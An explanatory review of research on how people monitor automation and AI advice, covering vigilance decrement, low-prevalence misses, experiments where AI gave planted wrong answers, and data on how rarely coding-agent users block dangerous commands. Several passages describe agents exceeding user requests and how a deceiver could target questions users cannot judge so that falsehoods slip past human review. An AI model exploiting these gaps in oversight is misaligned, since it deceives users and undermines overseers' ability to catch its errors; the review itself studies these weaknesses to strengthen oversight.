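If a machine's good record makes people careless, a longer record should make them more careless. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested this with 88 engineering students, who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. The students could check the diagnosis by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and answer a communications signal. They had learned to diagnose the faults without the aid, and the researchers had warned them that it was not perfect and told them always to cross-check it.

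Half the students saw the aid make a mistake at the start, and half did not. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

| | Accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Accepted it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the aid fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing one failure cut the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 20.4% to 4.5%. The length of the record made no significant difference. Students who had never seen a failure made fewer mistakes with the longer record, but with groups this small, that reversal could easily be chance. The results still fit those of Jones and colleagues, who found that students' trust in an AI advisor began high and fell only when they saw it make mistakes.

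After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking even then. Over the whole session, they looked at 97.4% of the information needed to verify the diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen the aid fail.

A near-perfect assistant seldom gives its users such an early warning. The treasurer gets one wrong answer a month, and she can learn from it only if she finds out that it was wrong, but she checks very little. With a worse assistant, she would notice enough errors in the first week to become cautious.

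The result is also fairly reassuring about people who have been trained and warned. Even the students who had never seen a failure looked at 92% of the relevant information, and four out of five of them rejected the wrong diagnosis. But each check took only a mouse click, and the students knew exactly what to open. Reichenbach and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with the same type of simulation, between 20% and 75% of participants accepted a surprise wrong diagnosis.

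Of the 11 students who got it wrong, six had not looked at everything they needed to. The other five had opened all the evidence that contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had just looked at, a lapse Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower than normal. The fifth student knew that the evidence conflicted with the diagnosis but still followed the aid.

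Five people are too few to show how common this is, but the result does show that someone can open a source without properly checking it. The treasurer could open the fee schedule, look at the line listing 5% and still believe she had confirmed 1%.

### Why attention fades on a long watch

Researchers studied rare signals before they studied automation complacency. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed more signals the longer they were on watch. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes his work as the first systematic study of the problem. In his best-known laboratory task, the clock test, participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps for up to two hours. Occasionally the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key when it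 did.

The double jump is easy to see. Detection still fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026), which cites a 75-year retrospective that ranks this vigilance decrement among the most robust findings in attention research.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the decline. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the explanations into underload and overload theories. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to keep a person's attention. Early versions attributed the decline to falling arousal, but this did not explain why people find such tasks tiring and stressful. Newer versions attribute it to attention drifting to other thoughts. According to overload theories, watching is hard work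 that uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which a person on watch has no chance to replenish.

The two families make different predictions about task difficulty. If overload causes the decline, a more demanding task should make it steeper. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, a study of electrical brain stimulation, cites experiments that found this, with a stronger effect in people short of sleep. If underload is the cause, an easier task should leave the mind freer to wander. People who report more mindlessness do worse at spotting infrequent targets, which is evidence for underload. Both processes may well be at work.

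On the underload view, a better assistant leaves its reviewer with less to do, which makes the reviewer's mind more likely to wander. On the overload view, monitoring suffers because checking takes effort, so shorter sessions and clearer evidence should help. Bailey and Scerbo found that monitoring was worst on the most demanding displays, which fits the overload view more easily.

The vigilance decrement develops over tens of minutes of continuous watching, so it explains more about a programmer who spends the afternoon approving code written by an AI agent than about the treasurer, who asks a question, reads the answer and goes back to her work. The signals in a vigilance task also disappear if nobody catches them, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An assistant's answer stays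 on the screen too, so checking it is closer to visual search than to a vigilance task.

### Missing what is rarely there

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for targets in cluttered displays somewhat like the images that airport baggage screeners see. Participants could look for as long as they wanted. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

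Radiologists and baggage screeners routinely search for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that North American screening finds three or four cancers per thousand women. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes later studies that found the same low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, skin lesions and driving hazards.

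There are two main explanations. One is that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes this as a shift in the starting point. When targets are rare, people start each item already leaning towards "harmless", so they need more evidence to decide it is a target. The other is that people give up sooner. After a long run of displays without a target, they search each one for less time and stop before they reach the target.

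In the treasurer's case, giving up early would mean closing the fee schedule before reaching the line about exit fees. A stricter standard of evidence would mean reading "5%" and deciding it must refer to some other fee.

Demanding more evidence when targets are rare can be rational, according to signal detection theory. Let *p* be the share of displays that contain a target, *M* the loss from missing one and *F* the loss from a false alarm. To minimize the average loss, a searcher should report a target only when the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M* times as likely with a target present as without one. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, that threshold is 1 when half the displays have a target and 99 when 1% do.

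The following table applies this rule to an imaginary ideal searcher. It assumes that the evidence from displays with and without a target follows two bell curves of equal width, three standard deviations apart, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Displays with a target | Evidence needed | Targets missed | False alarms on empty displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 7% | 7% |
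| 1% | 99 to 1 | 51% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 999 to 1 | 79% | 0.007% |

At 1% prevalence, an ideal searcher would miss half the targets, because doing so minimizes total mistakes. The strict standard produces 0.6 mistakes per hundred displays, while keeping the lenient standard would produce nearly seven, almost all of them false alarms. Wolfe's participants missed only 30% of targets, so by this measure they were more cautious than necessary.

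Missing a bomb is worse than opening a harmless suitcase. In the earlier AI assistant example, a missed error costs $500, 250 times as much as a needless check, which costs $2. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the user should check when the signs of error are at least about 4 times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. If one in 100,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to about 400 times. So a user who ignores a faint oddity in a very reliable assistant's answer is usually right to do so, at least when the stakes are ordinary.

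People usually raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This is evidence that they apply a stricter standard for what counts as a target, since less thorough searching alone would not obviously reduce false alarms.

The evidence that people quit searching early comes largely from tracking where they look. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that most misses in such searches happen because the person never inspected the target. In eye-tracking studies of radiologists, more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist hadn't looked at directly. However, as its title indicates, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the cause of this effect in searches of moving displays.

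### Are the misses only slips?

A simpler possibility is that people notice the rare target just after pressing the wrong key. Someone who has answered "nothing there" fifty times in a row may do so again out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by letting people correct their last answer.

Twenty young adults searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill. Each went through 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous response. The researchers gave no feedback.

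| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before making corrections, people with the extra key missed 27% of the rarest targets, about the same share as people without it. Those with the key then caught most of these misses on their own, and 94.4% of all their corrections fixed a miss. People without the key also slowed down after missing a target, although nobody had told them about the miss. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity made people respond hastily but had little effect on what they saw. They doubted that the problem would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and cited a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

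The experiment was clever but small. Only ten people had the correction key, and each saw 20 targets in the rarest condition. Their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result from ten people is weak evidence that rarity had no effect.

Later experiments showed that slips explain only part of the problem. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct themselves in harder searches, including one through simulated luggage, and the low-prevalence effect shrank but did not disappear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts habitual responding as the explanation in some circumstances, but notes that even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more when targets are rare. Haste does not seem to be the whole explanation either. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence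 visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues found that neither forced delays nor having two people search together improved the detection of rare targets.

The vigilance decrement also occurs even when people can confirm or correct their responses, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*.

The eye-tracking evidence is even harder to explain as slips, because people can't take back an answer about something they never looked at. But slips may explain many errors when the work is fast and repetitive. Someone who approves an AI agent's requests every few seconds will sometimes click "allow" and immediately regret it. An undo button would help that person, but it would not have helped the treasurer, who had no idea that anything was wrong.

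### What people know about how rare the targets are

Recent work suggests that the effect of rarity on misses may depend on feedback. Cox had 106 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of displays, and told them after each display whether they were right. When targets were rare, people missed more of them and gave up sooner on displays without a T, as expected. When 98 other people did the same task without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses. Instead, they raised more false alarms, as if they suspected that they were overlooking targets.

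Users of assistants seldom get feedback, so if people without feedback become more suspicious, a long stretch without problems might make these users more careful. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback either, and they still missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. Their rare targets appeared 2% of the time, compared with 20% in Cox's study, and they were told on screen in advance how common targets would be. Cox suggests that feedback works by making people confident that targets are rare, and telling them so in advance may have the same effect.

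Users of a well-regarded assistant resemble the people who have been told, because they have read that the assistant is accurate and whatever checks they make mostly confirm it. They may therefore behave more like the participants who missed rare targets, though nobody in these experiments was reading an assistant's answers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools earlier studies to examine how feedback changes the standard of evidence people apply.

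Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, the low-prevalence effect and the underload account from older work on vigilance may describe much the same lapse in attention.

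Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, found the effect in moving displays as well as still images. People watched for discs that stayed faint for too long, a task modelled on the work of lifeguards. Detection also depends on what people expect to find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted extra targets to keep searchers alert, but this helped only with rare targets that closely matched the planted ones. Similarly, a user who has learned to spot invented citations may be no better at spotting a wrong exit fee.

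### From rare targets to rare falsehoods

Most visual search experiments skip the most important step in catching an assistant's false claim, which is deciding to check it. Their participants are already looking, and they can tell a hammer from a banana by sight. A treasurer can't tell a false exit fee from a true one by reading the assistant's answer, and has to fetch the contract. The spacecraft simulation comes closer to this situation because the students had to open the evidence themselves.

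The faults in these experiments also followed a schedule unrelated to the participant's weaknesses. No one timed a fault for when a pilot was busiest or made a target hammer look like a harmless item. The ideal searcher in the earlier table suggests how much disguise could matter, especially when targets are rare. If targets are half as easy to tell apart from harmless items, the searcher's miss rate rises from 7% to 23% when targets appear in half the displays, and from 51% to 99% when they appear in 1% of displays.

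However, people can detect a deliberate falsehood by suspecting a motive, which a random fault doesn't have. The treasurer might wonder why the assistant is so keen on one firm, and so check an answer whose wording alone would not have prompted a check. An experiment without a deceiver can't measure this effect.

These studies did not test targets as rare as the ones an attacker might plant. Fleck and Mitroff would have needed two million displays to show one person 20 targets at a rate of one in 100,000. At their participants' pace, that would take about 1,900 hours. Estimates for such low rates have to extend a trend measured mostly between 50% and 1%, and the trend could flatten or steepen at lower rates.

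Finally, little was at stake for the participants. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people who are more motivated by the task itself miss fewer rare targets. A treasurer whose charity's reserves are at risk might well check more carefully than a student earning $15, if she thinks to check at all.

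## Controlled experiments with people taking advice from AI

In several recent experiments, people got advice in plain words, as users of an AI assistant do, and decided whether to act on it. The researchers knew whether the advice was right.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to each review 44 applications for a software engineering job. They worked for an hour at their usual rate, about $40 on average, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They decided whether to offer each candidate an interview, considering only mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' skills, so every decision had a correct answer. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the website recorded their clicks and time.

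Some recruiters had no AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85% of the time or one that was right about 75% of the time, and were told how accurate it was ("more than 99%" for the AI that was always right). Everyone practised on 12 applications with feedback, and those with an AI used it for the last eight. All the recruiters then did 32 more applications without feedback. The results cover only those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

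| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

(The accuracy, time and click figures for each AI are its estimated effect added to the average without AI.)

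Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often than recruiters with the 75% accurate AI, and spent about 11 seconds less on each application. The statistical evidence for the time difference is strong, but the evidence that the recruiters with the more accurate AI made worse decisions is much weaker. They were right one percentage point less often, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their confidence-weighted score was 0.2 points lower, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

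The comparison with no AI also makes the title a little misleading. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters working alone, and opened as much of it. Only the recruiters with the 75% accurate AI behaved differently, and they slowed down. A visibly fallible AI may therefore have made people more careful, rather than a good one making them careless.

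The 53% is also puzzling, because a recruiter who was right 72% of the time and ignored a 75% accurate AI would still agree with it in about 61% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated. Some recruiters may have deliberately disagreed with the AI. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit from the weaker AI, and they gained less from the perfect one (11 percentage points, compared with 17 for the less experienced).

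The perfect AI is the most similar to the assistants discussed here, and its results don't fit the claim well. The recruiters who used it had read that it was almost never wrong and had practised with it eight times. They still spent nearly as long on each application as people with no help, and overruled the AI about 15% of the time, always wrongly. However, they had been hired for an hour to review applications. Someone who asks an assistant a question in the middle of other work has less reason to redo the work themselves.

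### Would the AI do better alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation from the stronger AI. Their changes lowered accuracy to 74%. With the weaker AI, their changes made almost no difference. He thinks people should be taken out of simple prediction tasks like this one, rather than kept attentive.

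*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but beat both when the person was better. There was no overall shortfall among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

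It is therefore often sensible to defer to the AI when ordinary errors are the only concern. But an organisation that removes the recruiter to gain 11 percentage points of accuracy also loses someone who might have asked why the AI kept recommending one agency's candidates.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Recruiters could have been responding to this wording. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

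Even the better of the two imperfect AIs was only 85% accurate, which is far from near-perfect. An assistant with that accuracy would give the treasurer four or five wrong answers a day, and the treasurer would surely notice.

### Why accuracy can fall and then recover

Dell’Acqua also built a mathematical model of how better AI could lead to worse decisions. A candidate is either good or not, and an AI gives each one a score *s* between 0 and 1. The AI's precision, *a*, determines how informative the score is. Good candidates get scores with density *as*<sup>*a*−1</sup>, and the rest get scores with density *a*(1 − *s*)<sup>*a*−1</sup>. If *a* is 1, the scores are random. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores cluster closer to 1 and the others' closer to 0.

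The recruiter uses Bayes' rule to turn the score into a probability that the candidate is good. They can then follow the AI or investigate, at a cost *C*, and learn the truth. If a right decision is worth 1, investigating is worthwhile only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

As the AI improves, the joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI first falls and then rises. A recruiter with a useless AI investigates everyone and makes no mistakes. With a better but imperfect AI, they sometimes trust a score that is wrong. With a perfect AI, they investigate nobody and again make no mistakes.

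An example shows where the low point might be. Suppose half the candidates are good and investigating costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. The AI alone is then right with probability 1 − 2<sup>−*a*</sup>, and the model gives these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Accuracy of the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
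| 85% | 49% | 98.4% |
| 99% | 3% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.97% |

Joint accuracy is lowest when the AI is about 85% accurate, though that point would move if effort were more or less burdensome. The recruiter's own payoff, which counts the effort saved, rises with each row down the table, so the employer, not the recruiter, has reason to complain about the extra mistakes.

The model assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, so the pair never does worse than the AI. Real recruiters, however, were right only 72% of the time on their own. Dell'Acqua notes that if effort improved accuracy without perfecting it, the curve would look more like a J, with the pair eventually doing better than where it started as the AI improved. The same assumption means that underrating the AI can never lead to worse decisions in the model, but some real recruiters made worse decisions by overruling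 a perfect AI.

Like the model by Athey and colleagues, this one gives no reason to fear a near-perfect AI that makes only ordinary errors. But it suggests how such an AI could make it easier for a planted falsehood to go unnoticed. In the example, someone who wants a bad candidate hired must give that candidate a score the recruiter won't question. That score has to be above 0.90 with the 75% accurate AI, but only above 0.56 with the 99.9% accurate AI, because the recruiter has learned that even its middling scores are nearly always right.

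### Does a good record make a lie more effective?

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, described earlier, the advisor persuaded 23 of 24 students (96%) to accept a false answer after a perfect record, and 15 of 21 (71%) after a mixed one. Only seven students held out, one in the first group and six in the second.

The researchers tested each figure against chance but did not test the two against each other. An exact test on the counts suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With true and false final answers combined, the advisor with the perfect record succeeded 95% of the time and the one with the mixed record 80%, but the difference falls just short of significance (p = 0.086).

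On the last question, the students were on average only 21% confident in their original answers, and the researchers estimated that 40% of the students would have switched answers by chance.

A later experiment with 420 students set a harder test. The last question was now the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. These are the shares of students it won over in conversation:

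| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

An AI that students knew had been right four times talked two-thirds of them out of something they knew. Much of the effect came from the conversation, since a one-line hint from an AI with the same record persuaded only 25%.

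The AI's record mattered only when students could see it. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that reliability lowers scrutiny, because users of real assistants rarely find out whether a particular answer was right. The treasurer knows that her assistant has never caused her trouble, which is weaker information than the students had.

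Even with feedback, it isn't clear that the good record added much. When the AI argued for a false answer in its first conversation, before it had any record, it won 61% of disagreements. That isn't far below 67%, although students were surer of themselves on the later question.

In the last experiment, online participants took advice from either GPT-5 or another person and received feedback each time. GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation and 90% in the last after a perfect record, but the rise was not significant. The 83% came mostly from conversations in which GPT-5 argued for the truth. In a fairer comparison, with true and false answers equally likely, its share rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), but that result weakened when the researchers used a broader baseline. Human advisors' share barely changed after a perfect record, going from 50% to 51%.

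Jones and colleagues say their results don't support the concern that occasionally unreliable models are especially harmful. They say high trust from the start is arguably more troubling.

That seems a fair reading of five short conversations, with two reservations. When an advisor starts by winning 80% of disagreements, trust has little room to grow. Participants had also presumably used chatbots before, and in the last experiment, 94% of the people advised by GPT-5 correctly judged that their advisor was an AI. Their trust in the first conversation may have come from years of mostly good answers elsewhere, in which case reliability had lowered their scrutiny before the experiment began. The design can't distinguish this from a general readiness to believe fluent explanations.

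### Suspicion and confidence

Even with feedback, students couldn't tell honest mistakes from deliberate deceit. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students thought an advisor that was always wrong was less likely to have made errors than one that was wrong half the time. In the third experiment, students rated the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive even without feedback, but they kept relying on it just as much.

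Across all four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their original answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to be won over to a false answer than to a true one. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. People who said they knew the subject well were no harder to persuade than anyone else, but people who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

An attacker would therefore do best to target questions the user has no firm view on. The treasurer had no idea what exit fee to expect, so a figure of 1% didn't conflict with any existing belief. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so such questions are easy to find.

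### How often people follow wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

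Participants with AI could consult ChatGPT on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% somewhat overstates the AI's influence, because many of these people would have given the same wrong answer without it. Accuracy is a better measure. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71% when it was set to give right answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones, and those two figures include people who never opened the chat.

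Access to AI also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident. They thus deferred to an assistant that was right only about half the time about as much as to a good one, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people without feedback don't adjust.

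People who said they trusted AI followed its wrong answers more often, and people who did well on a short intelligence test followed them less often. In the flight simulation described earlier, trust had very little effect on how well people monitored the automation. Attitudes may matter more when a person has to choose whether to consult the machine.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants could do better if they had a reason to. Half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they hadn't become more suspicious of all its advice.

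Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. With pay and feedback, people solved 46% of the puzzles on which the AI was set up to be wrong, compared with 64% when they worked without it.

Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two helped. The students in the other experiments became more discriminating with feedback but no payment, which suggests that feedback accounts for much of the improvement. That would be bad news for users of a near-perfect assistant. The treasurer has a lot at stake when she chooses a fund manager, but she won't learn that the exit fee was wrong until the charity tries to leave.

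*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the stakes separately. AI advice cut the rate at which people withheld judgment by about 30 percentage points, and raising the stakes did nothing to reverse this. The advice also lowered the share of correct answers, but by less when something was at stake (about 11 points) than when nothing was (about 17 points).

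### When people do look for themselves

People who check an AI's answer may still believe it when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was 75%.

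After doing their own research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many claims, most of them true, and people may have taken each claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

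Another possible explanation is that some of the questions were misleading, so that a careful search led to the wrong answer whether or not people had seen an AI's answer first. Ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer were right 73% of the time, almost exactly as often as those who had seen one. But two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With so few people, this is only a hint that seeing the answer first held back the people who were best at research.

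The treasurer could make the same kind of mistake. If she looked up the recommended firm, she might confirm that it exists, has a licence and earns respectable returns, and become more confident in the recommendation without having checked the exit fee.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues let participants question a chatbot freely instead of searching online. Their accuracy was 71%, slightly below the 75% the chatbot would have achieved alone. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the chatbot's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot later supported the right answer. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deceiving people.

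People's judgment is also unreliable when an AI is unsure, which is when it would be most useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looks at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and people who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Agarwal and colleagues recommended passing only an AI's uncertain cases to people. The result on these 122 questions suggests that those people should not see the AI's answers.

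Some results are less discouraging. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and when they were initially right, the AI misled them only 1.7% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake, missing 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from good advice. The 1.7% isn't directly comparable with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which counts only cases where the AI was wrong and the person had chosen to consult it. The teams also had their own answer to defend.

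But when more than one AI agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time. A user who checks one assistant against another could be misled in this way if both had read the same planted web page.

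## How closely people check deployed assistants

Outside the laboratory, checking an assistant's answer usually leaves no record. If a treasurer opens a contract to confirm the exit fee her assistant gave her, the company that runs the assistant never learns of it. The main exception is coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask permission before they act, so the software can log what users allow. The best usage records therefore come from programmers answering permission requests, which is related to checking an answer but not the same.

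### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they are approving.

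A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most requests are probably harmless. If 3% of requests are bad, a user who rejects exactly those will approve 97%. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, a user who never spots it but rejects 3% of the harmless requests, preferring to do the job another way, will also approve about 97%. Telling these two users apart requires some record of which requests were bad.

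Anthropic suspects that users approve requests reflexively, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may well want a different approach to a whole task, while few have strong views about a command that lists the files in a folder.

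Users' settings are better evidence, since people can't check permission requests they have switched off. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. Some of these users may be working in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little damage, so skipping the requests could be sensible for them.

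*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request didn't give the user enough information to judge it (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading such a request carefully would not have helped. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often letting an agent act without asking leads to harm.

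### One dangerous command among many

The August article also describes an experiment in which the researchers knew which request was bad. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

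143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. An automated classifier, a separate AI model that judges each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of the 143 that testers blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers' decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but there are other possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. People who approve requests without reading them get through more, so careless testers may have been more likely to reach 50. Or a run of harmless requests may have convinced testers that the rest would be harmless too. That would be a poor inference, because 50 harmless requests only suggest that fewer than about 6% of requests are bad,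 by the rule of thumb given earlier.

The low initial level of scrutiny seems more important than its decline. Even early in a session, when the agent had little track record in it, about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Trust seems to have been high from the start, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Testers may also have been less careful than people are at work, because nothing of their own was at risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. However, the testers mostly missed a dangerous command that nobody had disguised, and an attacker would try to make such a command look harmless.

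Anthropic used the article to argue for letting the classifier review actions by default, instead of asking the user, in new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and the poor result for human reviewers supported that change. The article also gives no figure for how many safe commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. (In the earlier article, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic employees' own work.) This affects the comparison with the classifier more than the testers' own result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

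People did much better in an experiment where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven, averaging roughly eight seconds per decision.

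The low-prevalence effect would predict the gap between 60% and 13.6%, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Yan described each action in plain language, such as posting publicly that the user is travelling, whereas testers in the other study had to work out what a command would do. Yan's participants also seemed to respond to the consequences. Only 21% approved the public post, but 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which probably seemed helpful.

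### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some evidence of how checking changes over months of use, which a single session can't show. It found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

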